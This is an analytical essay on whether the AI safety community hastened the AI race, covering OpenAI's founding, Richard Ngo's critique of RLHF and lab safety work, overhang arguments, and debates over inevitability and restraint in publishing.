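Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to OpenAI in December 2015, the month it launched. His post, which later reached Musk, was mainly about the danger of giving the research away. Hoffman went further, arguing that a second leading laboratory would make the world less safe even if it kept its work to itself.

Like Hassabis, Hoffman valued a comfortable lead because it would give DeepMind time to check its work, and OpenAI was taking that lead away. He wrote that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it had been on its own. He thought this mattered most if AI might one day improve itself too fast for people to correct their mistakes.

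A careful laboratory could persuade itself to rush. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent if it tests its AGI thoroughly, 20 per cent if it skips the tests, and 50 per cent if its rival, which it trusts less, finishes first. Suppose also that it is sure to finish first if it skips the tests.

- **A distant rival** has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first while the laboratory is testing. The total risk from testing is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5, or 9.5 per cent, so testing is safer than rushing.
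- **A close rival** has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first. The total risk from testing is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5, or 32 per cent, so rushing looks safer.

On these numbers, the laboratory should rush once its rival's chance of winning passes one in three. The rival can make the same calculation, and then both rush. Distrust matters as much as closeness, because if the laboratory thought a close rival's AGI carried only a 20 per cent risk, testing would bring the total risk down to 14 per cent and again be the better choice. OpenAI's founders made both conditions worse, since they distrusted the people who controlled DeepMind and so set out to close the gap with it.

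Hoffman thought it more likely, however, that neither laboratory's work had much to do with superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would do harm by drawing money, talent and attention away from groups that studied the real problem. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. OpenAI's language models have since become central to the pursuit of AGI, so his first argument has held up better.

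He had discussed OpenAI with many people in the risk community, and some had tried to make the best case for it. But he had not found anyone who would say they personally thought OpenAI as originally conceived was a good idea.

One of Hoffman's readers pointed to the "unilateralist's curse", which helps explain how a community that feared a race could contribute to one. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even if all the others think it a terrible idea. Suppose that 20 rich people hear the warnings, and each has a 10 per cent chance of starting a laboratory. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent.

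The warnings had much less effect on ordinary AI researchers. Another of Hoffman's readers knew a researcher in a leading group who worried less about superintelligence than about being murdered by people who feared it. A third had worked at a machine learning start-up where colleagues debated the danger over lunch but could not see how their own clumsy programs would lead to it. These are only anecdotes, but they fit the reception Legg remembered. A few of the people who did believe the warnings had the money and confidence to act on them, and those few were not necessarily the most cautious.

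### Caution about speaking out

Few people made Hoffman's case in public over the next five years. Richard Ngo, the former DeepMind safety researcher, looked for earlier discussions when he wrote *What just happened?*. He found little from before ChatGPT besides Hoffman's essay, Alexander's objection, a post by the researcher Adam Shimi, and a partial defence of OpenAI by Jacob Hilton, who had worked there.

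Ngo was horrified to discover that he had voted against Shimi's post himself. He thinks he did it because he was afraid the safety community would alienate OpenAI.

In a reply to Ngo, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, said the company advised researchers on how to answer questions about existential risk. They were supposed to say that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, then steer the conversation towards health or the climate. It took months of internal argument to relax this advice. The former employee blamed the resistance on middle managers who did not understand that AGI might come soon, and said it did not come from senior leadership.

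This is one person's recollection, but it complicates the charge against the community. By this account, DeepMind in 2018 discouraged the staff who were building AGI from warning anyone about it, even though its founders had signed an open letter about AI safety three years earlier. Warnings about AI may have helped start the race, but competition also gave companies a reason to keep later warnings quiet.

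### Ngo's argument

Ngo worked at DeepMind until 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He mainly criticizes what people did after they accepted the warnings. The safety community's stated plan was to advance AI safety faster than AI capabilities. He argues that its members instead did some of the most important capabilities work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and called it safety research.

Ngo starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), DeepMind and OpenAI's 2017 method for learning from human preferences. Paul Christiano and others saw it as a first step towards supervising machines too capable for people to judge unaided. Ngo thinks the later steps mostly never came. Researchers applied RLHF to language models, and it helped turn them into products.

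Meanwhile Dario Amodei was leading OpenAI's effort to make its language models larger. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher there, recalled that the team struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to make them stronger. Christiano apparently opposed this internally, though he did not criticise OpenAI in public.

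In 2021 some safety researchers joined John Schulman's work on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as safety research, arguing that a model with access to information would be more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which one researcher from the time described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success is disputed. Christiano thinks a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had about the same effect. Ngo points to an earlier OpenAI experiment, InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. But the smaller model had been trained on the preferences of the people who judged it, which biased the comparison in its favour. When a reader pressed him, Ngo accepted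 that correcting for this might greatly reduce its advantage. He still thought it suspicious that Christiano had not discussed the result in his defence of RLHF.

Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can reliably trace all its consequences. He is confident, however, that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not have great power. He thinks they went wrong because it is easy to invent a story in which almost any work reduces risk, and because the AI risk community was too reluctant to challenge powerful people who told such stories.

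He includes himself in this criticism, saying that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. This makes his account useful evidence of how people at the laboratories reasoned, but it is weaker evidence of his former colleagues' motives, which he mostly infers from their choices.

### Geoffrey Irving and DeepMind's language models

Ngo's clearest example from DeepMind is Irving, who moved there from OpenAI. DeepMind was paying little attention to language models at the time. Its most senior scientists, especially Hassabis and AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, had strong ideas about which new algorithms would lead to AGI. They saw OpenAI's first two large language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2, as more like engineering. The few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI expected it to need a body, if only a virtual one.

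In a 2019 talk, Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, warned the company's safety team that AGI might be about six years away, because researchers could get there largely by scaling up existing methods. Ngo thinks almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg had any sympathy for this view. Leike's date was too early, but he was right that scaling would bring much faster progress than most people expected.

Hassabis doubted that a program could learn enough from text alone, since it would have no experience of the things the words described. Irving answered that people write down what they learn from experience, so a program could pick up much of it by reading. He made the case in a paper called "Language Is Enough", which he had first written at OpenAI and reproduced for his new colleagues.

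Irving also knew, but was not free to tell DeepMind, that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, quoted in *What just happened?*, Irving's arrival "tipped the balance", and he told DeepMind that it had to improve because a race had begun without its noticing.

In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others took over enlarging it, and Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The paper on Sparrow presented it as a way to make chatbots behave as people want. Ngo says the work was also important for Gemini. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but later admitted, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

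By this account, Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they were afraid of DeepMind building AGI, and a safety researcher from OpenAI then helped convince DeepMind that it was falling behind.

DeepMind would probably have moved into language models even without Irving, but later. OpenAI released GPT-3, which was about 100 times larger than GPT-2, in mid-2020, and any serious laboratory would have noticed. At the latest, ChatGPT would have forced Google to respond at the end of 2022. Irving's push may therefore have saved DeepMind between a few months and about two years. That could matter a good deal in a close race, but the race would have happened anyway.

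He may also have moved DeepMind towards a safer kind of AI. People at the company argued that a language model was a less dangerous route to AGI than an agent that learns everything by pursuing rewards. DeepMind's work on such agents included Gaia, the AGI team's virtual world of hunters and prey. A program that starts by learning from human writing seems easier to understand than one that starts by learning in a world like Gaia.

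Ngo thinks people mostly used this argument to justify what they already wanted to do. He asks why safety researchers at all three companies added reward training to language models if they were afraid of it. His objection is fair but not decisive, because RLHF adds a limited amount of reward training to a program that has already learned most of what it knows from text, so much of the supposed advantage could survive. The advantage shrinks as companies add more reward training, which they have had strong commercial reasons to do.

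Irving has since left DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute. He said that safety work in the laboratories both improves safety and speeds up AI. He still thought the arguments for this work were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

### The case for going faster early

Some safety researchers argued that faster progress could make AI safer by using up an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that would let AI improve suddenly later. The most important of these resources was computing power.

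Suppose that AI starts to show worrying behaviour when developers use 10 units of computing power, and becomes dangerous at 1,000. The largest available computer has 10 units today, and that number doubles every year. If developers start now, they will need about 6.6 years to get from the first warning signs to the dangerous system, because 10 × 2^6.6 is roughly 1,000. If they wait seven years, the largest computer will have 1,280 units, and they could cover the same distance as fast as they could write the programs. Starting now would bring the danger forward by a few months but give people years to study weaker systems.

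The argument depends on computing power growing at the same rate whatever developers do. If early success attracts so much investment that computing power quadruples every year, the dangerous system arrives after 3.3 years. People then have half as much time, both to study the weaker systems and overall.

AI investment rose enormously after ChatGPT. Ngo cites an estimate that it accounted for 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also remembers Altman arguing in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress would reduce the overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the overhang again.

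Two of Ngo's readers defended the argument on other grounds. One pointed out that it was meant only to slow the last stage before AGI, not to delay AGI itself, and that this remains valuable even if AI soon speeds up its own development. The other doubted that more money could raise the supply of chips much further, since manufacturers were already at capacity. Both points may be true of the next few years, but the original argument still fails because it depended on the assumption that early progress would not bring in much more computing power, which turned out to be false.

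### Would the race have come anyway?

Altman started OpenAI believing that nobody could stop AI, and people in the laboratories have used the same reasoning ever since. They argue that if someone else is going to build AGI, a worried person loses little by building it first.

There is good evidence that the safety community was too small to control the pace of AI development. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, used an estimate of about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 or more machine learning researchers. Only about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were on its main long-term safety team.

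The count of 300 people does not settle the argument, though, because influence in the field was so uneven. One well-placed person could redirect a company, as Irving apparently did at DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured scaling, which he calls "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported the scaling of GPT-2, so Mallaby was wrong to include him.

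Hao argues most strongly against inevitability. She says the race to build enormous models could only have started at OpenAI, with its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks she is wrong, because computing power was getting cheaper every year and somebody would eventually have tried. One of his readers guessed that the safety community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. Nobody has a good way to check that figure, but even half of it would be a large effect for such a small group.

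A longer reply to Ngo, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, focuses on the companies the community could not influence. It compares their models with others using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model. In July 2024, Meta's best open model was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In July 2025, Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, matched OpenAI's o3 and was one point behind a stronger version of o3. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to slow down, Meta or xAI could therefore have overtaken them quickly.

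This is a strong argument about what the three laboratories could have done in 2025, but a much weaker one about whether the race was inevitable in 2015, because by 2025 the followers were responding to the leaders. Companies invested heavily in language models after ChatGPT had shown their value. xAI is also a poor example of a competitor that would have existed anyway, since Musk founded it after years of hearing and giving warnings about AI.

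Ngo makes a related point about 2022, when OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each developed something like ChatGPT and safety researchers played important parts in all three projects. When these researchers said that someone else would do it if they did not, that person was most likely a friend at another laboratory who was saying the same thing. The launch of ChatGPT fits this description if OpenAI did rush it because of a false rumour about Anthropic.

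Google DeepMind's official policy includes the same reasoning. Its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, allows the company to consider what competitors have already released. If their models are as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". If every company follows such a rule, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, even though the reasoning may be correct for any single release.

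### What safety gained

Capability was also easier to advance than safety. A researcher can see at once whether a program has become better at writing or chess, and customers will pay for the improvement. It is hard to tell whether a method for controlling a superintelligence would work, because there is no superintelligence to test it on. People who divided their effort between the two could therefore have ended up with much more capability than safety without deceiving themselves. But the imbalance was foreseeable, since Legg had said in 2008 that friendliness would probably take longer than AGI.

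Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave the most detailed reply to Ngo. He agreed that much safety research had made AI more valuable and so sped up its development. He thought this was almost unavoidable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are failures to do what people want. He recognised his own approach in Christiano's and said he would change it if Ngo could show it had made matters worse overall. But he thought Ngo had counted the harms and assumed the benefits were close to zero.

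Marks suggested that things could be worse. Today's systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't try to, they often reason in ordinary language that people can read, and they are somewhat useful for tasks without a clear right answer, including safety research. He thought these advantages came largely from building AI out of language models.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than people expected but attributed most of this to luck. He compared safety researchers at the laboratories to people who see a great war coming and go to work on more accurate weapons. Their work may save civilians, but it also makes the weapons more attractive to buy. Marks had made a similar comparison but thought such work could still be worth doing.

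Some researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Transformer concluded that some of the biggest problems were far from solved. Two people changing their minds is weak evidence that the danger has fallen, but it counts against the idea that nothing useful has happened since 2015.

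Progress on safety is also hard to separate from progress in AI generally. One of the researchers on *Safetywashing*, a study of safety tests, told Ngo's readers that scores on about half the tests in the study correlated closely with general capability. A laboratory could do well on those tests just by building a more powerful model.

A better measure of the community's contribution may be the work companies would not have done for their own reasons. A business will eventually fix a chatbot that insults its customers, but it has less reason to study a failure that might appear only in a much more capable machine. By this measure, DeepMind's early papers on interruption and hidden scores look more valuable than Sparrow, even though Sparrow had far more effect on what the company could sell.

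### Worried people in charge

Another of Ngo's readers argued that the people who build AI will always decide how carefully to build it, so it is better if they are afraid. In this reader's view, if everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the field, Google, Facebook and university researchers would have kept developing it, though more slowly. People who later took warnings to politicians would have looked like outsiders, and the companies would have campaigned against them. Instead, the heads of the leading laboratories have said publicly that their own technology could cause a catastrophe.

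The best evidence for this view is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude. Amodei has said that the company had a usable version before ChatGPT came out but did not release it because it wanted to avoid speeding up the race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this. By waiting, Anthropic lost the chance to be the first name most people associated with AI, and OpenAI took that place within months. Some of Ngo's readers now wish Anthropic had gone first, because it would have had more influence over the public and politicians. They may be right, but releasing Claude early to gain influence would have meant giving up the restraint that was supposed to make that influence valuable.

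The record inside OpenAI is less encouraging. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* reviews the company's main internal struggles and finds that the people most concerned about safety won only two. One was Musk's departure. The other was a later compromise that left the non-profit with a special say over safety, and they needed outside help to get it, including from Nobel laureates and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When the board tried to dismiss Altman, most of the staff took his side.

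Marks, who works at Anthropic, also doubts that safety-minded employees can do much by pressing their employers, and he expects them to matter even less as AI takes over more of the research. That leaves the leaders, such as Amodei, who called for slower releases in September 2026. Such a call would be surprising from someone who had never taken the warnings seriously. But he was asking for help in slowing a competition that his own company was still in, and three laboratories run by people who knew the danger had not managed to avoid that competition.

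The laboratories had not agreed on when to stop. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival applied only when that rival was close to AGI, while Google DeepMind's rules referred to the risk of a particular release. One laboratory could reach its limit while the others still felt free to continue. The reply to Ngo suggests a joint set of tests with a common threshold, so that every laboratory would have to pause at once. Hassabis had proposed something similar at Asilomar in 2017, before ChatGPT and Anthropic existed, when fewer companies would have needed to agree.

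### The ideas that people kept to themselves

Some people in the community held back discoveries that might have sped up AI, and their experience gives a rough idea of what staying silent could achieve.

OpenAI delayed its paper on "scaling laws" by about six months. The paper showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Ngo criticised Amodei for publishing it but withdrew the criticism when readers told him about the delay. Once it came out, the paper still did a great deal to convince academics that AGI was plausible.

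More than a year before most of the field, an independent researcher known as Janus learned that language models do better when they write out their reasoning before answering. Ngo understands that Janus avoided spreading the idea widely because she was afraid of speeding up AI. A member of EleutherAI, an open research group, had also urged the group not to publicise it. Others found the technique anyway, and he now doubts that his caution made any difference.

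Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed similar improvements in early 2023 and chose not to write about them. He told Ngo that nobody gets credit for steps not taken. His group had trouble raising money and keeping staff, whereas a group that published such ideas might have become larger and better known. If restraint holds groups back in this way, the people who practise it will tend to have less influence than those who don't.

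These cases suggest that a few people keeping quiet could delay an idea by perhaps a year. They do not show what the whole community could have done together, since most of it never tried. But secrecy about methods would not have prevented OpenAI, because the prospect of AGI was enough to persuade Musk and Altman, and they could hire people who already knew how to do the research.
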